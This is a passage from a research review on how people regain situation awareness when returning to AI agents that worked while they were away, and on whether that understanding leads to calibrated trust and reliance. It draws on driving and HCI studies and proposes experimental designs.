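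Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people during a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to retrieve the goal when it had been suspended for longer, as the account predicts, and also when the interruption was more complex. The traveller may therefore take longer to resume after an hour of difficult meetings than after an hour's walk. These experiments involved no AI, and they timed people's return to their own goals, which no one had changed during the interruption.

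### When the work moves on without the user

An agent keeps working while its user is away. With a good memory, the traveller would recall her goal, her instructions and the payment rule. She would also recall the last thing she saw, the agent opening the conference's page, but that is now an hour out of date. She can't remember the hold on the flight or the agent's belief about the date, because she never knew about either. A cue, such as a note on her desk that reads "check flights", can even mislead her by reminding her of a step the agent has already completed.

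*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes the same difficulty with coding agents. In its example, a person asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. To continue, she has to remember that she asked for both, see that the PDF fix is missing, and decide what to tell the agent next.

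Resuming work with an agent after an interruption involves three problems that are easy to confuse. The agent's program has to keep running, which existing software handles well. The user has to find the right piece of work among several. She then has to recover its context, meaning the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next step. A list of well-named sessions helps her find the work, but it doesn't show her, for example, that a PDF is still broken.

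### Three measures of a return

The *resumption lag* is the time between returning to a task and the first action on it. The *recovery time* is the time between returning and reaching a set level of correct answers about the task's current state. For a *correct return*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards require a user to state the original goal, explain what changed and give a suitable next instruction. Three travellers show how these can differ, supposing that a researcher could see what they know without asking them:

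| Traveller | First action | Resumption lag | Recovery time (80% correct) | Correct return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approves the payment | 4 seconds | Never gets there | No |
| Second | Tells the agent to use this year's page | 150 seconds | 130 seconds | Yes |
| Third | Approves the payment | 200 seconds | 130 seconds | No |

The third traveller reads the trace carefully and could report that the agent is using Tuesday as the date. But she never compares Tuesday with what she knows about the conference, so knowing the agent's date does not prevent the mistake. The first traveller did best if we judge only by resumption lag.

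The lag also depends on what counts as the first action. In a 2009 paper, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analyzed 10,000 recorded programming sessions. According to Hapuarachchi and Edwards's summary, programmers rarely started editing again within a minute, and usually moved around the code and searched for context first. Their lag may therefore be a few seconds if opening a file counts as the first action, but it is usually more than a minute if only an edit counts. The recordings don't show what the programmers knew when they started editing. They also predate language-model agents, so most of the programmers were presumably looking for their own unfinished work.

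For agents, it makes sense to record both the user's first action of any kind and the first one that affects the work, such as an approval or a new instruction. The time between them is roughly how long the user spent looking before making a decision.

### How long do drivers need?

Research on automated driving has measured recovery more directly, because a driver who has been reading may have to take over the car within seconds. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each person saw 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars on the road. After each clip, the screen went black, and participants placed the cars on an overhead map of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own.

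Lu and colleagues divided the participants into two groups to make sure that longer clips did not simply have easier traffic. Both groups saw clips of the same traffic that ended at the same moment but started at different times. The researchers could then compare people who had to reproduce the same scene after different viewing times.

The longer participants watched, the more accurately they placed the cars, until the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. They glanced at the mirrors less often as time went on, which fits the idea that they first took in the overall pattern and then attended to individual cars. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, say distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. That may be enough time to judge the cars' positions, but the results above suggest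 it is too short to judge their speeds.

Other experiments, most of which Lu and colleagues summarize, add earlier and later stages:

| What the driver has done | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Looked up from the other activity | 0.5 seconds |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| Checked a mirror | About 3 seconds |
| Taken in where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Become as good at spotting a hidden pedestrian hazard as a driver who had been in control throughout | At least 8 seconds |
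| Judged the other cars' speeds | 20 seconds or more |
| Fully steadied the car | Up to 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the study |

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the figure for the hidden hazard. In this simulator study, drivers took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard appeared. The experiments in the table used different roads and tasks, so their results are not stages in a single driver's recovery. But they do show that drivers could have been holding the wheel for ten seconds before they could reproduce the layout of the traffic, so having hands on the wheel is weak evidence of what a driver knows.

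In a small pilot study for the experiment, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough for them, but participants in the experiment itself were still getting better at judging speed after that.

These studies all concern drivers' understanding of the road and traffic, and none tested whether drivers knew what the automated car had detected or was about to do. The times are also unlikely to apply to language-model agents, because a driver can see most of the traffic at a glance and has years of practice at reading it, while the traveller has to read an hour of text about steps she did not watch.

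### A test of recovery

Researchers could adapt the driving procedure to agents as follows:

1. Each participant gives the agent its task and then does something else for an hour.
2. Everyone returns to the same recorded run, and the agent stops at that moment so that the answer key stays fixed.
3. A computer randomly assigns each participant to answer questions 0, 15, 30, 60, 120 or 240 seconds after returning, and does not tell them when the questions will come.
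4. At that time the trace disappears, and the participant answers the probe questions once.

Questioning every participant at all six times would require fewer participants, but people would learn from each round of questions what to look for before the next. Lu and colleagues could question each driver 24 times because every clip showed new traffic.

Another group should get no questions until they act. When a user in this group sends an instruction or approves a payment, the software would hold it and ask the user what the goal is and what has changed. Resumption lag and the share of correct returns should come from this group, because the questions can't have affected either measure.

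Another comparison would separate forgetting from missing what happened. All participants would leave for an hour, and the agent would stop for half of them and keep working for the other half. Both groups would have the same time to forget. If the second group does much worse, most of their difficulty comes from changes they did not see, and a reminder of their own goal will not help them much.

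### An illustrative curve

Recovery probably starts fast and then slows down, as it did for the drivers. One simple curve with this shape is

A(t) = A∞ − (A∞ − A₀)e^(−t/τ)

Here A(t) is the average share of questions that people answer correctly *t* seconds after returning. A₀ is the share at the moment of return, and A∞ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of seconds people take to close about 63% of the gap between A₀ and A∞.

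Suppose that users get 40% right on their return, that the ceiling is 85% and that τ is 60 seconds. The curve then gives these scores:

| Seconds after return | 0 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 58% | 68% | 79% | 84% |

To find when users reach a level *p*, we solve the equation for time:

t = τ × ln((A∞ − A₀) / (A∞ − p))

For 80%, this is 60 × ln(0.45/0.05), or about 132 seconds. These numbers are invented, and an experiment would have to test the assumed shape of the curve.

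Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, fitted curves of this kind to people's errors in the number of cars they placed. People took longer to grasp a busier scene and never grasped it as well. The fitted values imply a time constant of about 1.2 seconds with four cars on the road and 3 seconds with six, and the error levelled off at about 2% with four cars and 7% with six. Lu and colleagues describe the fit as good, but each curve has three adjustable parameters and only six data points. They mention that a power function, in which performance keeps improving for longer, might fit better, and say that their model needs further verification.

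The starting point of 40% could come from memory and guessing alone. Of the eight multiple-choice questions about the trip, a user who has read nothing since her return can still answer two from memory, the one about the goal and the one about the payment rule. If she guesses among four options on the other six, she will get 1.5 right on average. Her expected score is then 3.5 out of 8, or 44%, without any knowledge of what the agent did. Researchers should plot the questions about changes separately, since these show what people learn after they return.

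The recovery time also becomes unstable when the chosen level is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 82% instead of 85%, users would need about 183 seconds to reach 80% instead of 132. If the ceiling were 79%, they would never reach 80%. But a ceiling is hard to measure precisely. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and 40 people are tested at each delay, the 95% interval around each average is about 6 points either way, which is more than the difference between the scores at 120 and 240 seconds. A study would need about 250 people at each delay for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It is more practical to choose a lower level, such as 70%, or to compare two displays at fixed delays without fitting a curve.

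A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps in individual users' understanding. Each user may know little until she opens the right screenshot and then understand nearly everything. If users open it at different times, their average can still follow the curve exactly. Designers should know which is happening, because users who learn gradually may need a shorter trace, while users who learn all at once need a quicker way to the screenshot.

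### A minute of tic-tac-toe

No study of current agents has measured recovery in this way, but one has measured the resumption lag. Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026), in *Souffleur*, had 48 people talk to a voice assistant on their phones about topics such as a weekend away for four friends. Half saw an ordinary chat transcript, and half saw Souffleur, a display that reduces the conversation to a few short topics, each with a line about what has been decided or is still open. Two to three and a half minutes into the conversation, a game of tic-tac-toe took over the screen for about a minute. Participants got no warning, because a warning lets people rehearse where they are and resume faster.

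The lag is the time from the end of the game to the person's first words. Among the 39 people in this analysis, the median lag was 2.9 seconds with the transcript and 3.3 seconds with Souffleur. In the statistical model, the lag was 1.10 times as long with Souffleur, but the 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.88, so either display could be considerably faster. A language model that was not told which display each person had used judged that 18 of the 21 people with the transcript and 15 of the 18 with Souffleur had continued the topic they had left.

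These lags are short, but the task was easy. The assistant stopped during the game, so nothing had changed when people came back, and they had only a few minutes of conversation to remember. Wolter and colleagues suggest that there was little to forget. The study therefore provides evidence about how people remember their own conversation after a minute, but very little evidence about what happens when they return to an agent that has been working for an hour.

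The lag also excludes people who never resumed. Seven participants, six of whom had used Souffleur, ended the conversation soon after the game. One explained that they finished because the option was there. If these people had lost track of the conversation, excluding them makes Souffleur look better than it was.

After the conversation, participants summarized it from memory. Their summaries contained only 27% of its main points after using the transcript and 22% after using Souffleur. People can evidently pick up a conversation within three seconds and still summarize it poorly a few minutes later. The scores may be low partly because the summaries were short, typically 20 to 30 words. The summaries measured knowledge of the conversation, and participants were not asked what the assistant believed.

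Six of the 22 people with the transcript said they recovered their place by looking at the screen, compared with two of the 24 with Souffleur. The last lines of a transcript are a good cue because they show what the person was just talking about. Wolter and colleagues conclude that a condensed display should show the latest exchange in full. For the traveller, though, the latest lines would be about hotels, and the date that matters would be much further up.

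### Supervising several coding agents

People who run several agents at once return to one or another of them every few minutes. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied 16 developers who did this with and without a tool that plans the work, logs each session and shows the state of all the agents on one dashboard. In each condition, the developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks. Afterwards they rated their awareness from 1 to 7:

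| Rating | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Redirected agents successfully | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first two improvements are large and statistically clear. The third is borderline after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the last two are not significant. Developers also completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool. They apparently found it easier to see which agent needed attention than to know what to do about it.

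These ratings are the developers' opinions of their own awareness. Long and colleagues did not test whether the developers knew what an agent had done or assumed. The developers also did not have to review the code, so they had less reason than usual to find out. They stayed at their screens throughout, so the study is a poor guide to how quickly understanding returns after an hour away.

The interviews suggest that the dashboard may weaken developers' own memory of what their agents are doing. Two developers said that working out what each agent is doing when they switch sessions normally reinforces their memory of it. With the dashboard, some did this less often. One described it as "giving up my internal representation", and another reported "not thinking as hard". If that is common, a dashboard could help users catch up faster each time they return but leave them knowing less about each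 agent when something goes wrong. A study could test this by removing the dashboard without warning and asking developers about each agent.

### Omo's planned test

Hapuarachchi and Edwards have designed a study that scores whether people return correctly. They built Omo, which gives each piece of agent work a fixed place to return to, such as a desk in a virtual room. One version runs in Minecraft and another in a programming tool. The idea is that a familiar place may remind people what they meant to do there.

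A planned study would compare an Omo room with a list of well-named sessions and with a flat layout in which each project keeps its position. All three give access to the same agents, files and changes. Participants would first get to know a few small projects, then return to them after a short break and again the next day. In the meantime, an agent would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return would count as correct only if the participant met all three criteria, however quickly they answered. The researchers would record unsafe instructions separately.

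The study has no results yet, and Hapuarachchi and Edwards say they have no evidence that such places help anyone but themselves. They also cite experiments in which walking through a doorway made people forget and going back to the original room did not restore the memory. Even if a place reminds the user of her goal, it can't show her what the agent changed.

The plan uses incomplete and unexpected work, where users are most likely to go wrong. Because each participant would use all three interfaces, they will know after the first return that they have to explain what changed, and may look more carefully from then on. Varying the order of the interfaces would spread this effect evenly but would not remove it. The first return is therefore probably the closest to ordinary use. The researchers will also have to decide which instructions are suitable, preferably with two judges who do not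 know which interface a participant used.

### Staying, leaving and coming back

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits of up to several minutes. The users said watching felt like wasted time, but leaving broke up their attention and made them lose the context they needed when they returned. They could not predict how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and reported often missing the end of a run even while watching for it.

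Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own, where users can ask about the work in progress. It also lists decisions the agent made without instructions, such as the formula it chose for the number of dishes at a shared dinner. In a study with 16 people, users left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 waits with it. Users said Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported a higher mental workload. The researchers logged where people were but did not test what they knew when they came back, so the design claim that staying nearby preserves understanding is still untested. Staying nearby would also be of little use during an hour-long task.

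*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and designs for people who will be away most of the time. They argue that a returning user should be able to understand the current state without reading the full history, and see at once what she can do next. If the agent can't establish the current state, the display should show that too. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a list of abilities that agents should have, similarly asks for enough status information for the user to resume control. These are also design claims. Jin and colleagues illustrate theirs with a prototype that reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen, but they report no test of whether people understand more when they return.

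### What a summary on return may hide

Users find long traces hard to review, and a summary can help, but Jin and colleagues warn that a compact display may hide rare but necessary decisions. A summary can also be out of date. In one of Omo's screenshots, the label beside an agent still reads "working" although the agent has finished. Hapuarachchi and Edwards recommend treating a status label as a hint about where to look and making the changes themselves reachable in one step.

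For the traveller, a summary might read "Flight on hold, comparing hotels, payment needed". This is accurate, but it omits the belief that led the agent to hold that flight, and anything the agent tried and undid while she was away. Suppose the agent had first found a flight landing on Sunday and dropped it because it thought she would arrive a day too early. That rejected flight would have been a strong hint that something was wrong with the date, but a summary of the current state would leave it out. A list of what has changed since she left, with the reason for each change, would be more likely to include it.

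A short summary also lets her act sooner, which is only an advantage if she acts correctly. Suppose that one display leads to an average lag of 40 seconds and 80% correct returns, and a shorter one to 10 seconds and 60%. If a mistake takes ten minutes to put right, we can add its expected cost to the lag:

average cost = average lag + share of wrong returns × time to put a mistake right

If a mistake takes 600 seconds to correct, the longer display takes an average of 40 + 0.2 × 600, or 160 seconds, and the shorter one 10 + 0.4 × 600, or 250 seconds. The shorter display is better only if a mistake takes less than two and a half minutes to correct. Cancelling a hold might be that quick, but buying a non-refundable ticket can't be undone, so for payments the share of correct returns should come before speed.

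## Does better understanding lead to better-placed trust?

A traveller who returns to find a request for payment may trust the agent, rely on it and feel sure that she knows what it has done. Trust is her attitude towards the agent, meaning how far she expects it to get the booking right. Reliance is what she does, such as whether she approves the payment, corrects the agent or redoes the work. Confidence is her judgement of her own knowledge. She can have one of these without the others. She might distrust the agent but approve the payment because the hold is about to lapse, or trust it and still look up the date because her employer is paying.

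He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, also treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that neither directly reflects the other. Researchers therefore measure them separately:

| | What researchers record | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Questionnaire ratings, or an estimate of how likely this result is to be right | Whether the result is right |
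| Reliance | Which results the user accepts, changes or rejects | Whether each result is right |
| Confidence in one's own knowledge | A rating given with each answer to a probe question | The answer key |

A questionnaire about the agent in general can't show whether trust is calibrated, because calibrated trust has to change from case to case.

Mistakes in reliance go in two directions, so they need two rates:

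over-reliance rate = wrong results accepted / all wrong results

under-reliance rate = correct results rejected or redone / all correct results

Suppose an agent books ten trips and gets seven right. The traveller approves six of the seven correct bookings and two of the three wrong ones. Her under-reliance rate is 1/7, or 14%, and her over-reliance rate is 2/3, or 67%. She made the right decision on seven of the ten bookings, the same number she would have got right by approving them all.

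### Seventy per cent every time

Researchers can also ask users how likely each booking is to be right. Suppose one user knows the agent's record and always says 70%. Another says 90% for the seven runs that turn out right and 30% for the three that turn out wrong. The Brier score, used earlier to check an agent's own labels, works for people too:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of runs, p is the probability the user states, and o is 1 if the run was right and 0 if it was wrong.

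| User | Seven right runs | Three wrong runs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 7 × (0.7 − 1)² = 0.63 | 3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 1.47 | 2.10/10 = 0.21 |
| Says 90% or 30% | 7 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.07 | 3 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.27 | 0.34/10 = 0.034 |

Lower scores are better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Giving a wrong run a 90% chance of being right adds 0.81 to the sum, while giving it 60% adds 0.36. Squaring also rewards honesty, because a user who thinks the chance is 70% can expect the best score by saying so.

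The first user's trust never changes with the case, so it isn't calibrated trust in the sense used here, and his estimates can't help him choose which bookings to stop. Statisticians would still call him perfectly calibrated, because his estimate matches the agent's average exactly. The second user's estimates are slightly off, since all seven runs she gave 90% were right and all three she gave 30% were wrong. But she can use them to approve the seven correct bookings and stop the other three.

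A user can estimate that the agent succeeds 70% of the time from a good mental model of it or a look at its record. She needs to know something that differs between runs to pick out the three bad ones, such as whether the agent took its date from this year's page or last year's. Knowing the agent's situation should therefore help her identify the bad runs. It will help less when a mistake doesn't come from the agent's beliefs. If the agent has the right date but clicks on the wrong day in a calendar, she could know all its beliefs and still have to check the booking to find the error.

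### How well do people judge their own knowledge?

*The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (Endsley, 2020), a meta-analysis, compared people's ratings of their own awareness with their scores on SAGAT and SPAM. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between these scores and the most popular self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), though some found a moderate one. Endsley attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload rather than their awareness. The outcome of a task can also affect ratings given afterward.

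Small studies often miss moderate correlations, so these results don't show that self-ratings are worthless. Endsley also judged them partly against her own method, SAGAT. In the game-building study, students' ratings tended to match their comprehension scores. Still, researchers can't assume that people who rate themselves highly will also score well.

It is more informative to ask for confidence with every answer. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, describes a method of this kind for military exercises. Participants read a statement, such as one saying that enemy tanks are leaving the city, mark it true or false, and rate their confidence from very low to very high. McGuinness calls the share of correct answers actual awareness and the confidence perceived awareness. The difference between them is the bias score:

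bias = average confidence − share of correct answers

If the traveller gets six of eight statements about the agent right and is 90% confident on average, her bias is 0.90 − 0.75, or 15 percentage points of overconfidence. A bias of zero wouldn't show that she is surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, so researchers can calculate a Brier score for her answers to check this. They should ask for her confidence as a percentage, since "high" could stand for many different percentages. A 1997 study of drivers that McGuinness cites asked for percentages and found that older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones and distinctly overconfident.

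True/false statements also let researchers separate what someone knows from how readily they say "true". McGuinness borrows the mathematics from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Imagine two users who each judge 20 true and 20 false statements about an agent:

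| User | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 18 | 8 | 75% | 1.53 |
| Cautious | 12 | 2 | 75% | 1.53 |

They are equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but the credulous user accepts four times as many false ones. If he treats payment requests the same way, he will approve more bad bookings.

Some evidence supports the method, as Moens and colleagues report that QUASA detected an expected difference in four of six studies. In one study, people's SART ratings rose with their QUASA confidence and fell with their QUASA accuracy, which fits Endsley's explanation. *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* used a related version with 22 firefighters, who judged 68% of statements correctly. They averaged 46.4 for actual awareness and 47.2 for perceived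 awareness, but group averages can match even if most individuals misjudge themselves. The statements were about a simulated emergency, so they measured knowledge of the task. For an agent, a statement could be "The agent took the starting day from this year's page."

### Code that looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied confidence and checking with a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several had realized only when something went wrong that they were no longer checking.

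In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills had an agent write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and a visible defect in two. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks that participants had to run, while code with a visible defect failed them and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, for example, the code added up members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could have found this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

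Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. They left the other 43 unresolved, an over-reliance rate of 61%, although in four of these cases the participant had recognized the defect but failed to repair it. In 34 of the 43, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. High confidence was a poor sign that a solution was correct, as it was with Magentic-UI's new display, which raised people's confidence in the errors they missed. On the hardest task, only one of 12 people resolved the defect, yet average confidence was 4.08. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, but their average confidence on silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

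Most participants did check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The code contains a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant does more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They check a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produce evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| They recognize the defect | 30 |
| They resolve it | 26 |

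Participants resolved two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The biggest drop comes between the second and third stages. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. Participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28% in the first, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice and the order of the tasks may have contributed to the improvement.

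Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked for it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only in comparisons between the same person's ratings. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they resolved. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, and finding a defect may make people feel they have been thorough.

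A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people were in the second group. There is also a discrepancy in the published counts. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs in the second group, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the evidence for a short-lived effect depends on a single task.

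Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for bodily signs of careful checking. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, and the pulse signal from smart glasses was too noisy to use. Eye movements differed between the two outcomes when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but this pattern did not hold consistently within individual participants. Participants spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

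The study measured whether people could find defects in a language-model agent's output, but not what they knew about the agent's beliefs. The researchers had planted the defects, so the one in the billing code may not have reflected anything the agent believed.

### Does it help to plan the work together?

People might judge an agent's work better if they have helped to plan it. A study by He and colleagues tested this idea with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old. The agent did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action and others let the agent act alone.

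For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person said yes to a flawless plan or no to a flawed one.

Involvement did not improve calibration overall. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 for plans in all four groups, and between 0.64 and 0.66 for execution. Three of the agent's six original plans were flawless and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every original plan would also score 0.50. Participants came close to doing that. In the group that had no part in planning or execution, the task averages imply that participants trusted 87% of the flawless plans and 86% of the flawed ones.

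The score for plans has a weakness, however. Participants judged whether the outcome would be correct, but the score compared their answers with a rating of the plan. In that same group, the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill led to a correct result 78% of the time, so participants who trusted it had good reason to but lost credit. The flawless plan for the trip to Japan led to a correct result only 6% of the time, because the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary later, yet participants who trusted that plan got credit. The score for execution, which used the actual result, also showed no benefit from involvement.

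Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan had put two transactions into one step, but made the flawless plans worse on average. The alarm task was done correctly in about 92% of cases when people left the plan alone and 78% when they could edit it. Correcting individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan.

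He and colleagues used a questionnaire scale for understanding and predictability, which records users' opinions, but did not test what participants knew about the agent. A traveller can edit "book a hotel from Monday night" without learning why the agent chose Monday. The study shows that taking part in the work doesn't guarantee calibrated trust, but it doesn't establish whether knowing the agent's beliefs would help.

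### What could be causing what

None of the studies of language-model agents discussed so far gave people a scored test of what the agent believed and then let them accept or reject its work. Older research links awareness to performance, but mostly awareness of the task. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that, of all the factors it examined, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness, so some tasks may make both awareness and good performance easier. Moens and colleagues also warn against assuming that awareness directly causes performance.

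Even a study that measured both understanding and well-placed trust in the same people would leave several explanations open. Suppose travellers who know that the agent has Tuesday as its date are also more likely to reject the flight. Their knowledge may have led them to reject it. Or they may have read the trace closely, and so learned the agent's date and separately noticed that the flight lands too late. Or they may be experienced travellers who understand agents better, check more carefully and would have rejected the flight anyway. Or they may have noticed the late arrival first, and learned the agent's date only when they went back to the trace to find out why.

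*Looks Fine to Me* gives some support to the expertise explanation. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In He and colleagues' study, people who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging its execution (a correlation of −0.20). Knowing the work seems to help more than being used to the tools. But both studies relied on people's ratings of their own experience, and neither tested how well people understood the agent they were using.

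The case for closer checking is mixed. People who resolved defects spent longer on the task, but those who improved in the second half did so mainly by checking better. Understanding where the agent got its information could help a user choose what to check.

Understanding can also be necessary but not sufficient. The returning traveller knew the agent's date but never compared it with the real one. Suppose that 80% of users know the agent's date, 80% know the real date, and 70% of those who know both compare them. If knowing one date is independent of knowing the other, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45% of users, will catch the mistake. With a perfect display of the agent's beliefs, all users would know the agent's date, but only 56% would catch the mistake. We should therefore expect even a display that works to have a modest effect on reliance.

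### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether understanding improves reliance, researchers have to change what people know about the agent while keeping everything else the same. They could show participants a mix of correct and incorrect finished bookings. Some errors would result from the agent's false belief about the date, and others from an unrelated mistake, such as booking a room for one guest instead of two.

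Before each decision, half the participants would read a short note about the agent's belief and its source, such as "The agent has Tuesday as the starting day, from last year's conference page." The others would read an equally long note about an unrelated detail, such as how many hotels the agent compared. Researchers would also randomly give participants one or four minutes with the trace. Because they can't assign years of experience, they would instead randomly choose some participants to take a short course in checking itineraries beforehand.

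| Explanation | What should reduce over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Understanding the agent | The note about its belief, even when people have equal time and training |
| Closer checking | More time with the trace, whichever note people read |
| Expertise | The course, whichever note people read and however long they have |

More than one of these may matter, and the design would also show whether the note works only for people who have taken the course. The bookings for the wrong number of guests are a control. If the note about the date helps people catch wrong dates but not wrong guest numbers, its content made the difference. If it helps with both, it probably just made people more careful. Researchers also need to measure the under-reliance rate, because a group that rejects more bookings of every kind has become more suspicious without getting better at telling good bookings from bad.

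A random subset of participants should answer probe questions, with confidence ratings, before they decide. The rest should decide without answering any, since a question about the date could prompt them to check it. If the note does not raise the probe scores, it has not improved understanding, so the experiment can't show whether understanding helps.

Researchers would need about 170 people with each note to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance on wrong dates from 60% to 45%, if each person judges one such booking. They would need considerably more to find out whether the note works better for people with training.
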